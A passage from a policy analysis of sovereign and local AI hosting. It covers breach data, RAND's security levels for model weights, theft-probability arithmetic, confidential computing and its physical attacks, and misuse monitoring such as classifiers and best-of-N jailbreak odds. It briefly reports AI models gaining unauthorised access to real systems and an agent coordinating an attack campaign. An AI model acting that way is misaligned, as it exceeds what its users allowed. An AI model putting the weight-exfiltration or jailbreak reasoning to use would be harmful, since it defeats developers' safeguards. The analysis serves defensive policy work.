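This overstates the loss. The two halves together still cover 100,000 addresses, so after 27 hours there is an 80% chance that one of them has caught the attacker. The delay arises only because that half may not warn the other. If the rule stops the company from exporting customers' names but lets it announce the flaw and the fix, nearly all of the loss disappears. Even without a warning, the attacker would make only about 1,600 extra probes on a list of 100 million addresses under this model, however fast it works. The harm would be much greater if the attacker probed ministries and power stations first.

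Three of the six authors worked for CrowdStrike, which sells this kind of centrally run protection, and Microsoft helped fund both papers. Both companies stand to lose from localization, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. A system that can warn every customer within minutes can also crash their machines almost as quickly, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in July 2024.

### What the breach data show

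Neither paper measures whether countries with localization rules suffer more breaches. American University professors William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr tried to measure this by compiling a global dataset of localization laws and comparing the security records of countries with and without them. The university's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes* (2026) reports that the laws had no discernible effect on the likelihood of breaches, and that countries with them were just as vulnerable to data theft and disruptive attacks.

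This weakens the case of governments that promote localization as a security measure. It also gives critics little support, because if localization damaged defences as broadly as "13 of 14" suggests, we would expect more breaches in the countries that require it.

A null result like this could also hide real effects. Many laws cover a single sector or demand only a local copy, so a national comparison may understate the effect of hard localization. Breach counts include only breaches that somebody discovers and discloses, and authoritarian governments, which often favour localization, disclose fewer. The number of laws is also uncertain. A widely quoted count of 144 measures in 62 countries comes from ITIF (2021), a report by a Washington think tank that opposes localization. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) gives nearly 100 measures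 in about 40 countries for early 2023, presumably on a narrower definition.

There is better evidence on privacy law as a whole. *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data* (Frailey, 2024) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing changes among those the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers with changes among those it doesn't. It finds that the GDPR reduced one measure of the stolen data on illicit markets by 60%. The GDPR restricts exports of personal data, but it also limits how much data companies may collect and penalises poor security. The last two provisions seem a likelier cause than the export rules, because thieves can't steal data that a company never collected.

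### India's payment data

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India gave payment companies six months to start storing their payment data only in India, so that its supervisors would have unrestricted access. Card networks objected that the rule would hamper fraud detection, which looks for patterns in transactions around the world. In 2019 the Reserve Bank clarified that companies could process payments abroad if they deleted the data there within a day. A global system can therefore still screen each Indian payment as it happens, but it can't keep a long history of Indian customers' habits abroad.

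In 2021 the central bank barred card companies that it judged non-compliant from signing up new Indian customers, starting with American Express and Diners Club on 1 May and then Mastercard on 22 July. Existing cards kept working. Mastercard handled about a third of India's card payments. RBL Bank, which issued credit cards only on Mastercard's network, had to switch to Visa and expected the technical work to take eight to ten weeks. The central bank lifted the ban on Diners Club that November, on Mastercard in June 2022 and on American Express in August 2022.

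No public figures show whether the rule made fraud or data theft rise or fall. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Data Localization*, which draws on Mastercard's chief security officer among others, says such laws weaken threat monitoring and fragment security routines. These are informed opinions from people whose work the laws make harder. The best-documented harm in India was disruption to banks, caused by the government's own sanction.

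### Apple's data in Guizhou

To comply with China's Cybersecurity Law, Apple handed its mainland iCloud service to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province, on 28 February 2018. Apple also moved the encryption keys for Chinese accounts to China. Until then, American law had generally barred Apple from giving users' photos or messages directly to the Chinese police. After the move, the police could request them from a Chinese company under Chinese law.

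The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple gave Chinese authorities no iCloud content and challenged 42 requests in the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect. In the three years after, it provided content in nine cases and challenged three requests. The newspaper also reported that state employees ran the computers and that Apple had given up the key-protection hardware it used elsewhere because China wouldn't approve it. It found no proof that the government had used its position to read accounts in bulk. Apple said it kept control of the keys.

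Chinese users may have gained some protection from American surveillance, but their own government can now access their data more easily. Keeping data in the country also didn't protect it from thieves. In July 2022 a hacker offered to sell records on about a billion people that appeared to come from the Shanghai police. Security researchers said a management page for the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year.

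### Portugal's census

In April 2021 Portugal's data protection authority gave the national statistics institute 12 hours to stop sending census data to the United States. The institute was using Cloudflare for the online census form, so the answers, including those on health and religion, passed through Cloudflare's network. The authority was concerned that American surveillance law applied to the company.

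Swire and Kennedy-Mayo cite the order as an example of what they fear, and it did remove a security service from a government website in the middle of a national census. But the institute went on collecting answers after it dropped Cloudflare. It could have avoided the problem by choosing a European supplier beforehand, which takes months of planning rather than 12 hours.

### When the central experts fail

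The case for pooling expertise depends on the central team doing its job. In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft links to China began reading email in its cloud. They had obtained a secret key that Microsoft's login system uses to sign the digital passes that let users in, and they used it to forge passes to other people's mailboxes. They got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

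The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, reported on the intrusion in 2024. It called the attack preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. The company had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and hadn't automated the job. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open government mailboxes. Microsoft never established how the hackers had got hold of it. (The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the next such failure may not get a public review.)

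The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because its staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers on a more expensive plan. This suggests that customers need their own security staff and access to their own logs, even when the supplier is one of the largest in the world.

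A national cloud with its own signing keys would probably have rejected the forged passes, provided it checked properly which keys to trust. Microsoft's software failed at that check, so a national operator running it under licence would have had the same flaw, although the stolen key would have been less likely to work there.

In early 2021 attackers exploited flaws in Exchange Server, the version of Microsoft's email software that customers run on their own machines. Microsoft published fixes on 2 March, and over the following days attackers broke into tens of thousands of organisations that hadn't installed them. The victims included the European Banking Authority and Norway's parliament. Microsoft's cloud email was not affected because the company maintained it centrally.

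The two incidents suggest a trade-off. One mistake in a shared service can expose many valuable mailboxes, as in 2023. Thousands of local servers don't share a signing key, but some of their owners will always be slow to patch. Which risk is worse depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service may prefer one key that opens everything, while criminals who demand ransoms profit from many poorly maintained servers.

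### Who would do the work locally

The European Commission estimated in 2023 that the EU was short of 260,000 to 500,000 cybersecurity professionals. Such estimates depend partly on how many people employers would like to have, so the number of unfilled jobs is probably lower. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in 2024 that 89% of the organisations it surveyed expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS 2. A sovereign host would recruit from the same pool, and at CADA's level 3 it could hire only EU citizens.

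Smaller national providers rarely publish the size of their security teams, so direct comparisons are difficult. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, while OVHcloud, one of Europe's largest providers, employs about 3,000 people in total. The comparison is unfair because Microsoft has far more products to defend and counted many engineers who were fixing them. A host that serves only a few AI models has much less to protect. Microsoft's large security staff also didn't prevent the 2023 intrusion.

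Some security work takes as many people at a small host as at a large one, however. A year has 8,760 hours, and a French analyst on a 35-hour week works about 1,575 of them after holidays. Keeping one analyst on duty day and night therefore takes about 5.6 people, and keeping two on duty takes about eleven, regardless of how many customers the host has. Ten national hosts would need about 110 people for this, while a shared centre could keep six analysts on duty with about 33. The people on duty would also have to guard the model's weights and watch for misuse, which few ordinary security analysts have been trained to do.

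A small host can buy security monitoring from a specialist, as most small organisations do, and a European rule still lets it choose among European specialists. But *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* reports that localization can raise a company's data management costs by up to 55%, and a host that spends its budget on duplicate infrastructure has less left for security staff.

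Staffing rules can also lead companies to hire local employees who lack the skills for the job. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had met this rule for years by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for engineers abroad, including some in China. Many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful, according to the report. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud within days of the report.

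CADA's level 2 would be harder to satisfy in this way, because it bars technical support from outside the Union. Local staff would have to solve problems themselves, and if the cloud runs an American company's software, many of the people who know that software best would be in the United States and unable to help.

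## Do more hosting sites make model weights easier to steal?

The people who guard a local model server have to protect the weights as well as the users' data, and a theft of weights is harder to repair. A hospital can change stolen passwords within hours, but nobody can recall a stolen model. The developer may not notice the theft, because the thief takes a copy and the original keeps working.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described what a thief gains from stealing model weights. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief can also train away the model's refusals. They can then use the model to write malware, for example, without the risk that the developer's classifiers or abuse team will catch them and close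 their account.

The harm from stolen weights shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one. A stolen copy of a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, would probably do the most damage in its first months. Theft isn't an issue for open-weight models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill, money and access, and defined a security level (SL) to match each. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The levels are therefore based on expert judgement, not counts of actual thefts.

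| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | All copies on a limited number of monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access; sweeps of the building for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
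| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers of security |

One of the 38 methods RAND lists for stealing model weights is to find an extra copy with weaker security than the original. Protecting the original better doesn't help against this, so RAND recommends that developers limit and track copies from security level 2 (SL2) upwards.

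The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose a server writes 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, and the hardware caps outgoing data at that rate, 40 kilobytes a second. A thief who takes over the whole connection would need about 289 days to extract a one-terabyte model, compared with 13 minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. But a thief who broke into ten such sites could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in 29 days, so the limit gives less protection as the number of sites grows.

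The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the top levels, opinions ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking nothing would stop the strongest states. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 site for running models. The design separates the system into strict compartments and uses data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. Such a site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and few visitors, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency response. RAND still calls for detailed designs and prototypes, so the first working site is presumably some way off.

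### What developers and the EU ask for now

Developers promise much less than SL5. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) introduced the company's ASL-3 standard with the release of Claude Opus 4. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's rewritten safety policy of February 2026 keeps ASL-3 security as a firm commitment but only recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that it would fall behind if it alone met the costlier requirements. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says SL5 isn't currently possible.

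In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). This gap matters for local hosting because a foreign government may directly employ the insiders at its own data centre.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's protections for both EU and Californian purposes. They include encrypted weights, multi-factor login and approval by several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In August, OpenAI tightened its security for Astra, then in development, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger encryption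 of the weights and isolated testing environments among the changes.

CADA has no criterion for the security of weights, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the subject. The code gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

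Signatories to the Code must say which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop roughly the same attackers. The Code covers foreign states only through a general reference to other expected attackers, so developers have some freedom to decide how seriously to take them.

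The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and arrange regular inspections of the sites. Developers should also use confidential computing "as appropriate". The Code exempts models weaker than one that anyone can already download. It doesn't limit the number of sites.

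A developer that shipped weights to a French ministry would have to list the ministry's servers in its register and arrange inspections of a building its own staff may not be allowed to enter. It would also have to report a theft to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, but if the ministry keeps all the logs, the developer may not learn of the theft until long after it happens.

### From one site to ten

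Suppose each site has a 1% chance per year of having its copy of the weights stolen. This number is invented, since there are no good public estimates. If a developer keeps copies at ten such sites and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

If nine of the ten sites are local, with smaller security teams and a 3% chance of theft each per year, the probability that all ten stay safe for a year is 0.99 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.753, and the chance of a theft rises to about 24.7%. Over five years it is about 76%, compared with 5% for a single site with a 1% annual chance.

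Extra sites protect a service against outages, but they also give a thief more chances, and one success is enough.

For most models, however, the comparison should start from several sites. Hyperscalers already copy weights to many of their regions, because a server in Frankfurt can't run a model whose weights are only in Virginia. The table shows how much the answer depends on the comparison.

| Sites (invented yearly chances of theft) | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
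|---|---|
| One site at 1% | 1.0% |
| One site at 1% and nine local sites at 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Ten sites at 1% | 9.6% |
| One site at 1% and nine local sites at 3% | 24.7% |
| Twenty cloud regions at 1% | 18.2% |
| Twenty cloud regions at 1% and one local site at 3% | 20.7% |
| Twenty cloud regions at 1% and nine local sites at 3% | 37.8% |

A provider with twenty regions adds only 2.5 percentage points to its risk of weight theft by supplying one local site, but supplying nine roughly doubles that risk. Each country may think the hosting requirement is harmless because it asks for only one site.

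The risks aren't independent either, because sites that share a login system or serving software can be breached through the same flaw. Suppose half of each site's 1% risk comes from causes that would expose all ten sites at once. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.995¹¹ ≈ 5.4% instead of 9.6%, because a thief who already has the weights gains nothing from a second copy. Shared causes therefore reduce the theft risk that extra sites add, although they also make duplicate sites less useful against outages.

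Attackers also choose their targets, so a group with the resources for one attempt would pick the weakest site. With nine local sites at 3%, it would succeed about 3% of the time, not 24.7%. The higher figure applies when many groups attack many sites. Even 3% is three times the risk of the single site.

The 3% may be too high for some sites. A defence ministry that already guards secrets could run a disconnected server at least as securely as a commercial data centre. It has armed guards and vetted staff, and no attacker can reach the machine over the internet. RAND's SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top-secret material, which few commercial sites offer. A hospital's server room is unlikely to have these protections. Under all of these assumptions, an extra copy lowers the risk only if it replaces a less secure one. Otherwise the increase in risk can be almost nothing or very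 large.

### Who is in the building

The two leaks that RAND cites both began with people who had legitimate copies. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week it was on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model, according to Mistral's chief executive. These cases support the worry about copies held by other organisations, but they can't be used to estimate how often weights are stolen, because neither company was guarding its weights the way developers now guard a frontier model.

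Local hosting puts more people near the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought developers must cut the number of people with access to the low tens to secure weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. The round-the-clock security staff of ten separate hosts would far exceed that number. Good software can let most staff run the model without being able to copy it, but technicians would still need physical access to repair the machines.

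The host's technicians, cleaners and contractors can also touch the hardware. At its own site, a developer or its cloud partner controls entry and searches for hidden devices, but at the ministry's site the developer has to trust the ministry to do this. A failed drive that the ministry throws out may contain part of the model. Disconnecting the server stops most remote attackers, though RAND lists attacks on isolated networks among its 38 attack methods and cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a severe breach.

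The host state could also take the weights by ordering a local company to hand them over, recruiting a member of staff or sending in the police. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets on their own soil, and its security levels are mostly based on the assumption that the thief is foreign. A friendly government may also be tempted to take them, for example if its own developers are falling behind.

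This conflicts with what the host state wants from sovereign hosting. A ministry that can keep the model running after an American order to stop has physical control of a working copy. If it refuses to delete that copy when told to, the developer will find the refusal hard to distinguish from theft.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates shows what conditions the US government can attach when American companies build abroad. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that American technology companies will build and operate with G42, an Emirati AI company. The first part is Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI. According to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, its first 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

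In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. G42 runs them under controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says are approved under Commerce Department guidelines, in a statement carried in Hit 96.7's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

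The two governments met again in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the Americans promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". G42 and its American partners were also considering a "common operating picture", presumably some form of shared monitoring.

On 14 July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. G42 and American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI no longer need a separate licence for each import of advanced chips, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) still advises exporters to confirm that the recipient and every end user are on an approved list, and to keep reviewing end use, sanctions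 and records.

These conditions are mostly about chips, because Washington's main fear is that the chips will end up serving China. Strict controls on entry and logins should protect weights too, but a list of approved buyers doesn't stop an approved buyer's employee from copying a model. The UAE's national security adviser also chairs G42, the host, so if OpenAI serves its best models from the campus, it will be trusting the Emirati government as well as a company.

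Washington has a strong hold over G42, which wants many more chips than it has and would seriously risk its access to them by stealing model weights. A ministry whose two servers meet all its needs has less to lose.

Larger sites can also spread the cost of security over more chips. Suppose good security costs $5 million a year per site, whatever the number of chips. A site with 35,000 chips would pay about $143 per chip each year, while a ministry with 16 chips would pay more than $310,000 per chip, far more than the chips themselves cost. Small sites will therefore tend to buy less security, unless they can share an already guarded building, such as one on a military base.

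### Can the hardware protect weights from their host?

Confidential computing might let a developer put its weights in a building it doesn't trust. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version that uses Intel processors and Nvidia chips. A developer would send encrypted weights to a local host roughly as follows.

1. The server's main processor sets aside encrypted memory for one virtual machine. The host's own operating system doesn't have the key, so an administrator can't read this memory.
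2. The AI chips start in a confidential mode. The system encrypts the connection between them and the processor, as well as the connections among the chips.
3. The processor and the AI chips produce signed reports of the software and settings they started with. This is called attestation, and the signatures trace back to the manufacturers.
4. The developer, who may be in another country, checks the signatures and compares the reports with the software it approved.
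5. If everything matches, the developer releases the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them inside the protected memory and starts answering requests.

An administrator who copies the server's disk gets only encrypted data. The protected memory also holds the prompts and answers, so the hospital's letters can stay private from the host too. In 2024 RAND's experts agreed that this approach was the next big step for weight security, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for running models this way.

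Attestation lets the developer verify which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws. An attacker who finds a bug in the approved serving program could still access the weights from inside the protected memory.

The more serious limit is that the host has physical access to the hardware. *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses this hardware to prove facts about large models, assumes an attacker who controls the host machine but excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping GPUs. These attacks are practical. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, refers to several published ones. In one of them, Battering RAM, a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory makes two addresses lead to the same location, which undermines the isolation the processor is supposed to enforce. Other researchers have mounted attacks by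 interfering with the processor's voltage or studying patterns in the encrypted data.

The AI chips also have weak points. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, cites earlier work on electromagnetic signals that leak from GPUs and on flaws in how GPUs separate users. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats the vendor's claim that secure hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access", but that claim looks far too strong given these weaknesses.

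Physical attacks on confidential computing take skill and undisturbed time with the machine. A dishonest technician on a short visit probably has neither, so confidential computing would remove much of the ordinary insider risk at a local site. A host state's intelligence service could have both. To protect against such a service, the developer also needs sealed cabinets, cameras and surprise inspections by people it trusts, and a government that wanted sovereign hosting may not agree to them.

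Confidential computing also lets the developer disable a model by withholding its decryption key. A server loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so it has to request the key again. If an order like the one in June 2026 forbade the developer to send the key, a French ministry's copy would run only until the next power cut or major software update. The ministry could avoid this by insisting on holding the key itself, but then it could also decrypt the weights and copy them.

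## Can misuse monitoring, fixes and recalls reach a locally hosted model?

A ministry that holds the decryption key can keep its copy of a model running even against the developer's wishes. It then has to prevent its staff and the model itself from doing harm. Developers normally do this remotely, because they can see the traffic and change the filters at any time.

Duan, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, describe five kinds of safeguard. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, and evaluate it before release. After release, they monitor its use and control who has access. The weights sent to Lyon include only the effects of training, so someone there has to set up monitoring and access control.

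### One request, from prompt to closed account

Suppose a technician at the Lyon hospital asks Fable 5, through an ordinary cloud service, to look for security flaws in the program that files patients' letters.

A classifier checks the request before Fable 5 answers. According to Anthropic, these classifiers block plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, because an attacker might ask the same thing. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The service would therefore probably block the technician's request, tell her so and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Classifiers also check the model's output and can step in partway through a conversation, in which case AWS charges Fable's price for the text up to that point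 and Opus's price for the rest.

Some misuse gets past any check that looks at one request at a time. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one works. If a classifier blocks each version 99% of the time, independently of the others, 100 versions give a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of at least one success. If the service keeps a record of earlier requests and suspends the account after about 20 blocked ones, the chance falls to about 18%. Attackers can also build a campaign from requests that each look innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

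To catch such cases, the service needs a log and a program that searches it for patterns. It often also needs a person to review the flagged requests, because harmful requests are rare and false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose ten in a million requests belong to attacks, and the program catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags about 10 real cases and 10,000 false ones. Closing accounts automatically would punish about a thousand innocent users for each attacker. If the reviewer confirms the misuse, the provider can close the account and improve its classifiers.

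| Step | Must anyone outside the host see the traffic? | Does it go stale without updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | No | Slowly |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | No, if they run beside the model | Yes, once someone finds a new bypass |
| Fallback to an older model | No, but the host needs a copy of that model | Slowly |
| Logging | No | No |
| Search for patterns across requests | Only to catch campaigns that span several customers | Yes |
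| Human review | No, if the host has trained reviewers | Yes, as attackers change their methods |
| Closing accounts | No | No |

A local host could handle misuse monitoring, fixes and recalls itself if it had enough skilled people. But it would know little about attacks on the developer's other customers, and it would probably still depend on the developer for new classifiers.

### How long the Fable 5 fix would have taken

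After Amazon's researchers reported the bypass that led to the 18-day suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

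Everyone who used Fable 5 through Anthropic had the new classifier as soon as the model returned on 1 July. If a ministry had been running Fable 5 on a disconnected server, its staff would have had to learn of the fix, download it on another machine, check it for tampering, carry it to the server, test it on the ministry's own work and install it. Copying a small classifier takes minutes, so testing and approval would take most of the time.

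There seem to be no published figures on how quickly such fixes reach disconnected AI models. For comparison, in 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two weeks by default to repair new flaws that attackers were already exploiting. A ministry that tests each update for a week and installs updates once a month would take about 22 days on average to install a fix, and up to 37. Anthropic is creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and promises to start countering the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them, but the ministry would still have to wait for its own installation date.

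The delay is less dangerous than it sounds because only ministry staff can send requests to the model, so a bypass that spreads online helps only them. Slow updates would do more harm in a partner cloud, where a local company decides when to install them and thousands of outside customers can use the model.

A disconnected host could also use a severity score to decide which fixes are urgent. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft one for jailbreaks. It depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Weaker models could produce the same exploit as the June bypass, so it would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, and the ministry could probably have waited for its monthly update.

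The fallback is harder to host locally, because the ministry would need a second set of weights and probably more chips to pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Without them, its staff would get a refusal.

The ministry might also decline the fix, because its own programmers would deal with the false alarms while most of the benefit would go to potential victims elsewhere. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that increasingly restrictive frontier models slow down security teams during live attacks, while attackers face no such limits. The complaint is fair, and Anthropic partly accepts it by giving Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to defenders it selects. A local host, however, could exempt itself from the safeguards without Anthropic's approval.

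### Thirty days of logs and "zero operator access"

Since 9 June, Anthropic has required prompts and answers on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors to be kept for 30 days so that its systems can look for patterns. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that employees can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each visit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers" but lets it study and counter jailbreaks.

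The rule caused particular trouble for customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. According to InfoQ (2026), prompts for all earlier models had stayed inside AWS, and companies had approved Bedrock on that basis. In June, AWS warned that data would leave AWS for customers who opted into the new terms. AWS has since changed those terms. AWS's *Data retention* now says that Bedrock keeps the text inside AWS for up to 30 days, that AWS may have people review it, and that Anthropic doesn't receive it. Customers who don't agree to this can't use Fable 5 on Bedrock unless they have a special exemption. If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, the text is stored in the region that processed it, so a hospital that needs its logs in one country has to check that setting too.

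AWS also makes a promise that seems to contradict this. *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, reports that AWS promises "Zero Operator Access" for Mantle, its new engine for running models on Bedrock, meaning operating staff can never view inputs or outputs. But customers who use Fable 5 through Mantle must still accept human review. Both can be true if the engineers who run Mantle see nothing while separate reviewers read stored copies. That distinction matters little to a hospital bound by medical secrecy, because someone at AWS may still read the letters.

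The promise is easier to keep in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. In May, AWS announced that it would add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI there. It lists only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 as requiring human review. Customers can therefore get the strongest privacy promise with the models whose developers worry least about misuse.

### Checks that no employee reads

OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed systems that search for patterns without showing their staff any conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November.

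In Anthropic's version, the service stores prompts and answers in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. An automated system checks a rolling window of them for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. (In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.) If the system finds something, it writes an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security staff investigate using their own logs. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the checks.

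According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the alerts go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. OpenAI also receives an alert, but sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Customers who appeal can share the conversations. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report them.

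These designs would suit the hospital well, but they make it harder for the developer to learn about new attacks, which may go unnoticed for longer if nobody at Anthropic reads the strange conversations. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the data to train classifiers either. The customer also investigates itself, which works for a bank with one dishonest employee but not if the bank's management is behind the misuse.

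Outsiders have little means of checking how well the systems work. OpenAI had not released technical details with its preview, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the approach feasible but hard to verify, and thinks it shifts investigation work to the customer. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes confidential computing and remote attestation as stronger, auditable proof of who can access the data. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

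Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible organisations use the Fable models in their own internal business applications without log retention until the new system is ready. The real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. Anthropic evidently considers the staff of a known company a smaller risk than the general public. By the same reasoning, a disconnected copy in a well-run ministry may be tolerable even if the developer never sees its logs.

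### Two EU rules that pull apart

CADA would make it harder for a developer to receive even a brief alert. Read literally, its ban on exporting data generated by a service, which applies from level 2, would stop OpenAI from sending its American staff a warning about a French ministry's account. OpenAI could send the warning to a team in Dublin, but would then have to show that its American parent couldn't access it.

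The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, requires developers that sign it to monitor their most capable models after release to check that the risks are still acceptable. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer doesn't need to hold a ministry's prompts to comply, because the Code's possible monitoring methods include privacy-preserving logging, user feedback and rewards for people who report flaws. But a developer that has supplied a disconnected copy depends on the ministry to report problems, and would be wise to require those reports in the contract.

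The next table shows what remains of monitoring, fixes and recall in each of the five arrangements. The times are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Who searches the logs | When a new classifier takes effect | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional endpoint | Provider, or its software reading logs that the customer holds | Within hours | Developer or cloud company |
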